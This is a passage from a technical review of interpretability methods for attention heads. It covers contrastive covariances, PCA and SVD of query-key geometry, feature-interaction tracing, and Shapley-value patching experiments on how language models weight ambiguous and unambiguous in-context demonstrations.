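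A second set of prompts listed nine objects in labeled boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and then asked which box held one of them. A model can find the answer by order, going to the second box because jam was the second object, or by the word "jam" itself. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had already found evidence that Llama-3-70B-Instruct matches by order. They used stories about two characters and their drinks. In one story, the right answer was "coffee" and the other drink was "beer". They replaced the vector at the final token with one from a second story, where the right answer was "tea" and came at the other position in the order. In a range of middle layers, this changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer", not "tea". The vector carried the answer's position in the order, and the model then looked up the drink at that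 position in the original story.

Lee and colleagues isolated order by always asking about the same object and shuffling the list. They isolated word identity by taking the key of the right box from the original prompt and from a copy in which another object replaced the one in question. In the nine heads that found the right box at least 30% of the time (guessing would give 11%), order usually took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps of the same size did almost nothing.

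### When the largest variation is not the match

Lee and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys after projecting them onto the directions they had found. For categories and for order, the first principal component separated queries from keys. The match appeared only in the second and third components, where queries for a category lined up with keys of that category.

A gap between two groups is enough to produce such a first component. If two groups of equal size have averages a distance $D$ apart, the gap alone contributes a variance of $D^2/4$ along the line between them. But if all keys have the same coordinate on that line, that coordinate adds the same amount to all their logits, which doesn't change the softmax output.

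In the shared PCA plot by Wang and colleagues, unambiguous keys lie closer to the queries along the first component. If that component mainly separates queries from keys, as it did in Llama, this closeness does not show that a key matches a particular query. The component may still give unambiguous keys larger dot products with every query in these prompts, whereas being a fruit gives a key an advantage only when the query is for fruit. Measuring the component's contribution to the dot products would show whether it does.

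PCA on the unprojected vectors found the order feature in its first few components, but it could not show how many dimensions the feature had, and it did not locate word identity.

PCA also worked well on attention heads that count. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence or string remains. Each prompt contained random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters. They compared the key at the end of the second string with the queries at each position in the third. In two of the heads, the key and query were most similar when the current position equaled the length of the earlier string. In the third head, the peak was skewed, with queries at early positions matching the keys of longer strings. On the first three principal components, queries and keys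 lay on similar curves, aligned by length. An earlier study had found the same geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in heads used to decide where to break a line.

Before comparing the vectors, Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the average key from the keys and the average query from the queries. The first subtraction leaves attention unchanged, but the second can alter it, because

$$q\cdot k = (q-\bar q)\cdot k + \bar q\cdot k$$

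The last term favors the same keys for every query. It is irrelevant when testing whether position 20 matches length 20. But in prompts with ambiguous demonstrations, it could account for the entire effect, because the final token's query may favor keys from unambiguous demonstrations in every prompt.

Relevant keys can also lie mostly outside the directions of greatest variance. In *Don't Read Everything*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) hid one unusual sentence among about 120 filler sentences. For each key, they measured how much of its squared distance from the average key lay in the 16 directions of greatest variance. This share was lower for the unique words in the hidden sentence than for the filler at every layer of both models they tested. The gap averaged 0.21 in a model with linear attention, which omits softmax and needs less compute, and 0.11 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which uses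 standard softmax attention.

Rare words contribute little to the overall variance whether or not anyone asks about them, so the result may reflect the words' rarity as much as their relevance. Le and colleagues also caution that useful keys may lie along high-variance directions when the target is a frequent pattern or follows a template. A few-shot prompt is a template repeated several times, so their finding may not apply to demonstrations.

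### Splitting a logit into explained and unexplained parts

Once the query directions for a feature are known, one can ask how much of a logit they account for. Let the columns of $U_{\text{order}}$ and $U_{\text{word}}$ be the query directions for order and word identity, and let $P = UU^\top$ be the projection onto each set. Lee and colleagues divide the query into three parts:

$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,q, \qquad q_{\text{word}} = P_{\text{word}}\,(q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_{\text{rest}} = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{word}}$$

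The parts add up to $q$, and the dot product is linear in $q$, so the logit of key $j$ splits exactly:

$$s_j = \underbrace{\frac{k_j\cdot q_{\text{order}}}{\sqrt d}}_{\text{order}} + \underbrace{\frac{k_j\cdot q_{\text{word}}}{\sqrt d}}_{\text{word identity}} + \underbrace{\frac{k_j\cdot q_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt d}}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap is counted as part of whichever one is removed first. Lee and colleagues remove the order subspace first because it has fewer dimensions.

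In the example, word identity contributed more than order, though it also had more dimensions. The split also showed partial errors that would be easy to miss in the attention weights. Part of the order score went to one wrong box, and part of the word score went to another.

Only differences between the keys' logits affect attention, so the unexplained part of a logit can look more important than it is. Suppose the right box has a logit of 12, made up of 3 for order, 4 for word identity and 5 unexplained. A wrong box has a logit of 7, made up of 1 for order, 1 for word identity and 5 unexplained. The unexplained part is 42% of the right box's logit, but it is the same for both boxes, so the right box's lead of 5 comes entirely from order and word identity.

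The part labeled "order" may also include information unrelated to order, because it contains everything in the key that lies along the query's order directions. In gemma-2-2b, the split would apply only to the logits before the model caps them.

### Directions in the weights themselves

The contrastive method needs prompts in which a chosen feature matches or fails to match. An alternative is to decompose the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines every logit of a head apart from the effect of position. Its singular value decomposition has singular values $\tau_m$ and pairs of directions $g_m$ and $h_m$, so that

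$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m \tau_m\,(x_i\cdot g_m)(h_m\cdot x_j)$$

A pair adds to the logit only if the gathering token has a component along $g_m$ and the supplying token has one along $h_m$. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the pair to a key and a lock.

These directions need not correspond to anything meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when they do. It proves that if a head learns to attend exactly when the gathering token has one feature and the supplying token has another, the head's matrix ends up with a single pair of singular vectors. If features are spread evenly over all directions, this pair points exactly along those two features. In simulations, the alignment also held for many pairs of features at once, up to the number of dimensions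 in the head.

In a real model the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors follow features, a few terms of the sum should explain why a head attends more to one token than to others. They used sentences in which the model must identify who receives an object. For the attention heads involved in this task in Pythia-160M, one to four pairs of singular vectors were typically enough to account for how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. The largest contributions sometimes came from pairs with the smallest singular values. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few pairs.

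This count can make the explanation look simpler than it is. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the full lead, and terms can be negative. If three pairs contribute 5, −3 and −1 to a lead of 1, the count is one because the first pair alone exceeds the lead, even though the other two cancel most of its contribution. The test with rotated vectors used a separate measure of concentration that does not have this problem.

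Even when a singular direction is well isolated, the decomposition does not identify what it represents. *AttSVD* (2026), which uses related decompositions to compress a model's stored keys and values, warns that its directions are not named concepts. They mix position with content, and they describe one head on one prompt without explaining the model's prediction.

### Features that nobody has to name first

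The main limit of contrastive covariances is that the researcher must specify the feature in advance. If the researcher looks for order and word identity, the method will find those and leave any third feature in the unexplained part. A feature that always varies with the chosen one is a worse problem, because it is mistaken for the chosen one. In four of the five ambiguous tasks of Wang and colleagues, ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations also differ in whether words are repeated or changed, so $\Delta C$ cannot separate ambiguity from repetition.

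Anthropic's researchers avoid choosing features by hand. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned features. If $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the strengths of features $f_m$ and $f_n$ at the gathering and supplying tokens, the logit becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

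Sorting the terms by size gives a list of the feature pairs that most raised or lowered the logit. In a multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer matched a "correct answer" feature at the right option with features indicating that the model was about to answer such a question. Some of the logit came from the constant bias on the query side, so these heads favor correct answers somewhat whatever the query. Kamath and colleagues could change the model's answer by weakening the "correct answer" feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

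The same pair of features can have opposite effects in different heads. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, the features for "yellow" and "banana" raised the logit in one group of heads and lowered it in another. With "red" in place of "yellow", the effects reversed.

The method needs a trained dictionary of features, and it leaves an error wherever the dictionary fails to rebuild a vector. Such errors prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the "correct answer" feature arose. The list of terms also explains only one logit at a time, while the attention a key receives depends on the logits for all the keys in the prompt.

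*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026), from the same group, is a tool for exploring heads. It computes PCA plots for every head, but these are used only to suggest hypotheses. The plots cleanly separated three unrelated behaviors in one early head of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the head that selects answers, they showed a single cloud, even though the feature terms had a consistent pattern.

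Luger and colleagues also found a head in which related tokens repel each other. They generated 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, and then named the country. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. Before the head applied its query and key matrices, countries and their own cities were slightly similar. A contrastive covariance would find this relation easily, but its singular values would look the same as for attraction, and only the angle between $u_i$ and $v_i$ would show the sign.

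All of these methods explain the logits of one head at a time, but a match may be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a language model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One query piece was active on certain linking verbs (the class that includes "is"). This piece and a key piece together detected "it" followed by such a verb. The method doesn't require researchers to name a feature in advance, but the model had only four layers and 67 million parameters.

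### How the method would apply to demonstrations

For the past-tense task, the query would come from the final colon of the intact model, and the keys from the output word of one demonstration. One contrast compares these two prompts:

> let: let, set: set, make: made, swim:
>
> let: let, set: set, put: put, swim:

The key at "made" is $k^+$, the key at the second "put" is $k^-$, and the query comes from the first prompt in both cases. The two keys are at the same position and follow the same text. Averaged over many verbs, $\Delta C$ would contain the directions that distinguish unambiguous from ambiguous demonstrations, mixed with those that distinguish changed from repeated words. Running the same contrast on the Japanese task would remove the repetition.

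If every prompt has the same task, the query will hardly vary and $\Delta C$ will have a rank close to 1, as it did for the categories in Llama. The result would then add little to comparing average dot products. Pooling prompts from several tasks would be more informative. A single strong pair of directions would suggest that the head has one general signal for unambiguous demonstrations, while several pairs would suggest that queries for different tasks favor different keys.

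A stricter contrast keeps the demonstration itself and changes what comes before it:

> let: let, set: set, make: made, swim:
>
> go: went, take: took, make: made, swim:

The pair "make: made" makes the task clear in the first prompt, whereas the task is already clear before that pair in the second. The words and position are identical, so the keys can differ only through context. In the uncontextualized run, demonstrations cannot exchange information, so the two keys must be equal and $\Delta C$ must be zero, which we can use to check the procedure. The contrast would also test whether a demonstration's key loses its advantage once earlier pairs have revealed the rule, as the attention weights for ten past-tense demonstrations suggested.

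The directions would then need to be tested on verbs and tasks that were not used to find them. Swapping coordinates within the subspace, and comparing the effect with that of the same swap in random subspaces of the same rank, would show how much of the preference those directions account for.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied contrastive covariances to ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations. Wang and colleagues do not cite the method, which came out three months before their paper. Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning among the applications they would most like to see for their own method. For now, the causal evidence on demonstrations comes from experiments that replace whole keys, queries and values.

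## Swapping keys, queries and values to test cause

To test whether query-key alignment affects the function vector, Wang and colleagues recorded queries, keys and values in one run of a model and inserted them into another. In one experiment, they swapped keys between ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations and measured where the attention went. In a second experiment, they combined the attention from one run with the values from another and measured how well the resulting function vector worked.

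### Swapping keys between demonstrations

The key swap uses the uncontextualized run, in which demonstrations cannot take in information from each other. For the prompt "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt and save the final colon's query in every function-vector head.
2. Run it again, but replace the keys of "let: let" and "set: set" with keys from unambiguous demonstrations, such as "buy: bought", recorded in other past-tense prompts.
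3. Compute the attention weights from the saved query and the new keys.

The reverse swap leaves the two ambiguous demonstrations alone and gives "make: made" the keys of an ambiguous pair such as "put: put".

The query has to be saved because the swap covers the heads in every layer. New keys in the lower layers would change the information the final token gathers there, which would then change its queries in the middle layers. Each replacement demonstration has the same number of tokens as the original, so every token keeps its position and rotary encoding.

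Each swap removed the preference for unambiguous demonstrations and left a pattern that depended mainly on position. This would be expected if the keys cause the preference, because each swap gives all the demonstrations the same kind of key.

One direction alone would not have been enough, because the new keys come from other prompts and might attract less attention for that reason. Suppose that two of five demonstrations are unambiguous, that their keys have an attention logit of 1, and that the other three have a logit of 0. Ignoring position, each unambiguous demonstration gets 32% of the attention and each ambiguous one 12%. If any key from another prompt lost 1 from its logit, replacing the unambiguous keys would produce an even split, just as if the kind of key mattered. But replacing the ambiguous keys would lower their logits to −1 and raise each unambiguous demonstration's share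 to 42%. The predictions are these:

| Explanation | Unambiguous keys replaced | Ambiguous keys replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of key matters | preference disappears | preference disappears |
| Any key from another prompt loses attention | preference disappears | preference grows |
| Any key from another prompt gains attention | preference grows | preference disappears |

Only the first explanation fits both results. But the swap replaces whole keys, so it cannot show whether informativeness or a change of form attracts the attention. Swapping only the coordinates in a chosen subspace would help distinguish these two possibilities.

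The preference that the key swap removes is also the smaller one, since most of the preference in the past-tense task appears only in the intact model. The swap explains the preference that exists before contextualization but does not test what causes the increase with contextualization.

### Crossing attention with values

Contextualization can change a head's output by changing the attention weights, which depend on queries and keys, or by changing the values that the weights combine. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a two-by-two design. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value, a head's output at the final token in each of the four settings is

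$$o(a,b) = \sum_j \alpha_j^{(a)}\, v_j^{(b)}, \qquad a, b \in \{0,1\}$$

where 0 stands for the uncontextualized run and 1 for the contextualized run. They summed these outputs over the function-vector heads and scored each sum by its highest injection accuracy, $F(a,b)$:

| | Uncontextualized values | Contextualized values |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontextualized queries and keys | $F(0,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ |
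| Contextualized queries and keys | $F(1,0)$ | $F(1,1)$ |

$F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)$ are the scores of the two ordinary runs. For $F(1,0)$, the heads attend as they do in the intact model, but the values contain no information passed from one demonstration to another. For $F(0,1)$, the values come from the intact model, but the heads attend as they do when no information passes between demonstrations.

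Changing the values does not alter how much task content a head can get directly from a demonstration. Even an uncontextualized value at "made" can carry the information that "make" became "made". The design measures only what contextualization adds to the values, so a small effect does not mean values are unimportant for the task.

Gao and Gao took classification prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and exchanged the two labels throughout, which reversed the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values at the label tokens in nine upper-middle layers reproduced 86% of the exchange's effect. In those prompts, the values carried the label itself, and the keys carried the class of the sentence before it.

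### Dividing the gain

The total gain from contextualization is $G = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. How much of it comes from queries and keys can depend on whether one changes them before or after the values. Wang and colleagues average the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players:

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\bigl[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\bigr]$$

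$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\bigl[F(0,1)-F(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[F(1,1)-F(1,0)\bigr]$$

In an invented example, $F(0,0)=0.40$, $F(1,0)=0.60$, $F(0,1)=0.45$ and $F(1,1)=0.70$. Contextualizing the queries and keys adds 0.20 if the values are uncontextualized and 0.25 if they are contextualized, so the average effect is $\phi_{QK} = 0.225$. Contextualizing the values adds 0.05 if the queries and keys are uncontextualized and 0.10 if they are contextualized, so the average effect is $\phi_V = 0.075$.

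The two shares sum to 0.30, which is the total gain. Wang and colleagues write that this holds when the effects are additive, but it always holds, because $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ cancel when one adds the two formulas. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, the survey that they cite for the method, list this property as "efficiency" and state it for every game. (Their definition gives the empty set of players a score of 0, so one must first subtract $F(0,0)$ from all four scores.)

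Additivity means something else, namely that each change has the same effect whatever the state of the other. The departure from it is the interaction

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

which is 0.05 in the example. The Shapley value gives half of it to each side:

$$\phi_{QK} = F(1,0)-F(0,0) + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \phi_V = F(0,1)-F(0,0)+\tfrac12 I$$

This equal division can hide a harmful effect. If $F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)$ stay at 0.40 and 0.70 but $F(1,0)=0.50$ and $F(0,1)=0.35$, the Shapley values are still 0.225 and 0.075. But contextualized values now lower accuracy by 0.05 with uncontextualized attention and raise it by 0.20 with contextualized attention. The four scores are more informative than the two shares, and Wang and colleagues plot both.

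Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in patching experiments generally, the measured effect of patching one component includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions can make a component look more important than it is or hide its importance entirely, and they grow with the distance between the original and patched vectors. The two-by-two design at least reveals the interaction between attention and values, which a single patch would not.

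### Results across models

Wang and colleagues computed both Shapley values in 270 settings. The 180 ambiguous settings combine six models, five tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the demonstrations. The 90 clear ones have a single arrangement. Queries and keys counted as active in a setting if their Shapley value was at least 0.05 (5 percentage points of injection accuracy), and the same threshold applied to values. The table shows the number of settings in which each was active, by model. Settings where both were active appear in both columns.

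| Model | Ambiguous: queries and keys | Ambiguous: values | Ambiguous: neither | Clear: queries and keys | Clear: values | Clear: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 25 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 28 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 27 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
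| All | 146 of 180 | 56 of 180 | 31 of 180 | 37 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

Queries and keys were active in 81% of the ambiguous settings, and values in 31%. Values were active without queries and keys in only 3 of these 180 settings. In the clear settings, neither queries and keys nor values were active more than half the time. This makes sense because choosing among demonstrations matters less when they all point to the same rule.

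Queries and keys were active in most ambiguous settings in every model, but how often values were active varied widely. They were active in 22 of 30 ambiguous settings in Gemma-2-9b, but in only 3 in Gemma-2-27b and 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two are the largest models of their families in the study, so values may matter less in larger models. But the trend is uncertain with only three models per family, and it doesn't hold between the two smaller Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned, unlike the other two Llama models. In the clear settings, values were active more often than queries and keys only in Gemma-2-2b, the study's main model.

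The 180 settings are not independent tests, since each combination of model and task appears six times. Some settings near the threshold may be on the wrong side of it by chance. If each accuracy came from 100 independent test inputs and was near 50%, its standard error would be 5 percentage points, and so would the standard error of a Shapley value. Using the same test inputs in all four settings would reduce the Shapley value's error. The advantage of queries and keys in ambiguous settings is too large and consistent across models to be explained by sampling error, but small differences between models may not be real.

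Also, only positive effects can pass the threshold. A Shapley value of −0.10 is below 0.05, so the "neither" column can include settings where contextualization made the function vector worse. Likewise, in a setting with active queries and keys but inactive values, the values may have made it worse.

### Values that help or harm

Wang and colleagues report that contextualizing the values sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. To look for a reason, they kept the queries and keys contextualized and compared the average function vector with contextualized values to the one with uncontextualized values. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from roughly 0.75 to 0.98, or angles of about 41 to 11 degrees, so contextualizing the values changes the vector's direction moderately. In clear tasks with three demonstrations, the similarity was typically above 0.9, but it fell as the prompts got longer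 and each demonstration could take in information from more of the others.

For the ambiguous tasks, they also computed two average function vectors, one from prompts with only ambiguous demonstrations and one from prompts with only unambiguous ones. Contextualizing the values usually moved the function vector closer to both averages, with a larger shift toward the unambiguous one.

This shift seems helpful, so it does not explain why contextualized values sometimes do harm. Wang and colleagues caution that a trend in averages may not hold for individual prompts. A contextualized value at "made" may also contain information from "let: let", an example that fits the copying rule too. The value would then pass on some of the ambiguity that the attention weights had reduced. The movement toward the ambiguous average would fit this explanation, but no experiment has tested it.

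### One head or many

The patches cover all heads in the model, while the shared plot of queries and keys shows only the top-ranked head. However, if queries, keys and values are all fixed to their recorded vectors, each head's output depends only on its own vectors, so patching the 188 heads of gemma-2-2b outside the function vector has no effect on the score.

The effect could still come from any of the 20 selected heads. Contextualizing the attention changes the function vector by

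$$\Delta v = \sum_{h}\sum_j \bigl(\alpha_{h,j}^{(1)} - \alpha_{h,j}^{(0)}\bigr)\, v_{h,j}$$

where $h$ runs over the selected heads and $v_{h,j}$ is the value after the head's output matrix. This sum splits exactly by head, so one could calculate how much the plotted head contributes to the change. Wang and colleagues report no such breakdown. The separation of keys in the plot may therefore belong to a head that accounts for little of the improvement.

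In the circuit that Gao and Gao studied, removing the 20 heads that matched test sentences to demonstrations lowered the log-odds of the right label in Qwen3-4B by 0.74, but removing any one of them lowered the log-odds by at most 0.09. If function-vector heads work similarly, a plot of one head can illustrate the mechanism even though that head contributes little to the overall effect.

### Queries and keys move together

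The two-by-two design switches queries and keys at the same time, so it cannot determine which of them improves the match. If contextualization changes the query by $\Delta q$ and the key of token $j$ by $\Delta k_j$, the attention logit changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{q\cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q\cdot k_j + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The first term comes from the key alone, the second from the query alone, and the third appears only when both change. Separating them would take a design with three factors and eight settings. The key swap doesn't separate them, because it compares two kinds of key within the uncontextualized run. Wang and colleagues patched queries alone in a separate experiment, but they corrupted the text of the prompt and left contextualization on.

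Gao and Gao tested keys and queries separately, again in Qwen3-4B. Changing the class of one demonstration's sentence lowered the log-odds of the right label by 2.87, and patching only the keys at the label tokens in the nine upper-middle layers reproduced 82% of that drop. To isolate queries, they replaced the outputs of two heads with those from a prompt whose test sentence belonged to the other class, which lowered the log-odds by 0.53. When they held the attention queries in the later layers at their original values, only 0.04 of that drop remained. Both keys and queries therefore matter when a model compares a test sentence with demonstrations. In the past-tense task, however, the match between them need not depend on the test input in this way.

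A gain from queries and keys may also have a cause other than a preference for unambiguous demonstrations. Queries and keys were active in 37 of the 90 clear settings, where every demonstration is unambiguous, so the improvement there must have come from some other change in attention, such as a more even spread over positions or a shift from separators to output words. The same changes could contribute to gains in ambiguous prompts. One could isolate the preference by changing only the total attention on each demonstration and preserving how each head divides it among that demonstration's tokens.

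### A better function vector and a better answer

Higher injection accuracy does not show that the model answers "swam" more often in the original prompt, because later layers may correct a poor function vector there or fail to use a good one.

Each of the four scores is also the maximum over many layers and scales, so it mostly reflects the function vector's direction. If contextualization only made the vector longer, a smaller scale could offset this and the score would stay nearly the same, although the extra length might matter in the original prompt.

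High injection accuracy also does not guarantee that a vector represents the intended task. A forum post, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a given number of months forward or back. The prompts used to extract them contained only a few different months. Injecting the vectors tripled accuracy on prompts without demonstrations, but they made the model name a month next to the one in the prompt, regardless of the number requested. An improvement in $F$ could also come from a vector that encodes a different rule but gives the right answers on the test inputs.

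Injection can also put the model into a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states with three common intervention methods. They illustrate the problem with a circle of radius $r$ that contains all natural states. Combining the horizontal coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the vertical coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the center. Such a state can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses.

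Two of the four settings similarly combine parts of two runs. But Wang and colleagues record the function vector right after the selected heads, before later layers can respond to the unusual combination. The risk arises mainly when they inject the vector, which they multiply by up to 25 in gemma-2-2b.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often this happens. They first tested a detection method on language models to which they had added hidden pathways, so they knew which interventions succeeded by the wrong route. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on single units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, one method that searches for effective directions relied on such activity in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. The detector was unreliable when each unit stayed in its normal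 range and only the combination was unusual. Most successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore probably worked by a normal route, but these tests did not include function vectors multiplied by 25.

A more direct test would keep the demonstrations in the prompt and avoid injection. One could run the intact model on "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:", replace only the selected heads' queries and keys with their uncontextualized versions at the final colon, and measure how much the probability of "swam" falls.

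## Whether the examples or the test input set the query

The final token is the same colon in every prompt, so its query in the first layer is always the same, apart from rotation. In later layers the query varies because lower heads have copied information to the colon from the demonstrations and the test input. Either source could produce a strong match between this query and the key at "made". The demonstrations may have moved the query toward the keys of pairs that reveal the rule, or "swim" may have moved it toward the keys of similar words, as in the similarity account of Yu and Ananiadou. The attention weights could be identical in both cases, so researchers change one source at a time to find out which one caused the match.

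### What the links between positions carry

Bakalova and colleagues looked for the smallest set of links between positions that gemma-2-2b needs to perform five tasks. They cut a link by replacing the keys and values passing through it, in every layer and head, with those from a prompt of random words.

They first kept only the links from each demonstration's input to its own output, from each output to the final token, and from the test input to the final token. With these links alone, the model processes each demonstration separately and combines the results at the end. Then they added links between demonstrations. With 10 demonstrations, the accuracies in percent were:

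| Task | Intact model | Separate demonstrations | With added links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Copying | 100 | 96 | none added |
| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Capitalization | 99 | 55 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |

Separate processing kept at least 85% of the intact model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and capitals. The added links raised this to at least 90% on every task. In most cases, these links ran only from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. The same links preserved at least 90% of the accuracy in the versions of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the largest version, separate processing reached 80% accuracy on capitals, close to the intact model's 89%, but only 34% on capitalization, compared with the intact model's 100%.

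To find out what the links to the final token carry, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the outputs with ones from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy stayed the same, so the particular words have no detectable effect. When the replacement pairs had the right kinds of words but broke the rule, as in "France: London", the model failed on four of the five tasks, so in those four the links carry the rule. The exception was person to sport, where accuracy stayed above 90% of its original level as long as each pair had an athlete and some sport.

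*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found a less complete separation between rule and words. The task was to continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as A-B-A. Wessel recorded the outputs of a few heads at the final token of a prompt with ten demonstrations and inserted them into a prompt with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared any words. But outputs from a prompt with different words produced only 69% of the improvement in gemma-2-2b and 52% in Qwen3-4B. So in some tasks, the information that reaches the final token in gemma-2-2b is partly about specific words.

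The links between demonstrations mostly carry information about the kind of word involved, and in the capitals task some of this information reaches the final token through the test input. Bakalova and colleagues replaced only what the final token reads at the test input, taking the replacement from a prompt whose earlier inputs were random words instead of countries. With three demonstrations, accuracy fell from 79% to 58%. When the replacement came from a prompt whose earlier inputs were other countries, accuracy was 80%. The vector at "Germany" therefore also contains information about the inputs before it, so the test input is not a fully separate source for the query.

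### Swapping queries within a task

Bakalova and colleagues also tested the similarity account. On the links from outputs to the final token, they replaced only the queries, or only the keys, with ones from other prompts for the same task. If the model had to find the demonstrations most like the test input, this should have disrupted the matching between queries and keys. Across five tasks and two prompt lengths, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points and rose more often than it fell. With 100 test inputs per task, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Bakalova and colleagues concluded that the final token does not favor demonstrations for being similar to the test input.

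This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Every demonstration in these prompts follows the same rule, so a head could attend most to the verbs most like "swim", and the model could still answer correctly if the swap moved that attention to other verbs. The result shows only that the right answer doesn't depend on such a preference. In classification, the demonstrations have different labels, so a shift in attention can change the answer.

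The swap also stayed within one task, and a query from another past-tense prompt would still contain any information about the past tense. The swap therefore cannot show whether attention depends on the task, although Bakalova and colleagues infer that these links convey the task only through values, not through the allocation of attention.

### Prompts with conflicting demonstrations

In ambiguous prompts, it matters which demonstrations the final token attends to. Bakalova and colleagues tested past-tense prompts in which seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous. The intact model got 95% right, but when the demonstrations were processed separately, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies of the test input. With only three ambiguous demonstrations out of ten, accuracy under separate processing was 95%. Short prompts are harder even for the intact model, which got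 66% right when two of three demonstrations were ambiguous, as in "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:".

Links between neighboring demonstrations raised the 56% only to 68%. A larger set, which included links through the separators, reached 90%. Within this larger set, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the final token reads at one kind of demonstration:

| Demonstrations changed | Source of the new keys and values | Accuracy |
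|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90% |
| the seven ambiguous | prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 90% |
| the seven ambiguous | prompt with only unambiguous pairs | 94% |
| the three unambiguous | prompt with only ambiguous pairs | 2% |
| the three unambiguous | prompt with only unambiguous pairs | 46% |

The 2% is unsurprising, because that change removes every pair that shows a change of tense. The 46% is more informative, because the new keys and values still come from pairs like "make: made", but the model had processed those pairs without any ambiguous ones nearby. An unambiguous pair therefore works much better if its vectors also reflect the ambiguous pairs around it. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that this context lets unambiguous pairs override misleading ones.

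The context could make the key at "made" attract more attention, or it could make the value there more effective. Replacing keys and values together cannot distinguish between these explanations, but results from Wang and colleagues' two-by-two design favor the first for most ambiguous prompts.

### Replacing only the query

To test whether the examples or the test input set the query, Wang and colleagues made two corrupted versions of each prompt. One kept the original test input but took its demonstrations from an unrelated task, for example "China: Beijing, Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, swim:". The other kept the original demonstrations but changed the test input. They ran the intact model on a corrupted version, recorded the final token's query in every head, and inserted these queries into the model's run on the original prompt. The keys and values in that run stayed the same, so any change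 in attention came from the query.

In most ambiguous tasks, corrupting the test input mainly lowered the total attention on the demonstrations, while corrupting the demonstrations mainly moved attention from unambiguous demonstrations to ambiguous ones and usually reduced injection accuracy much more.

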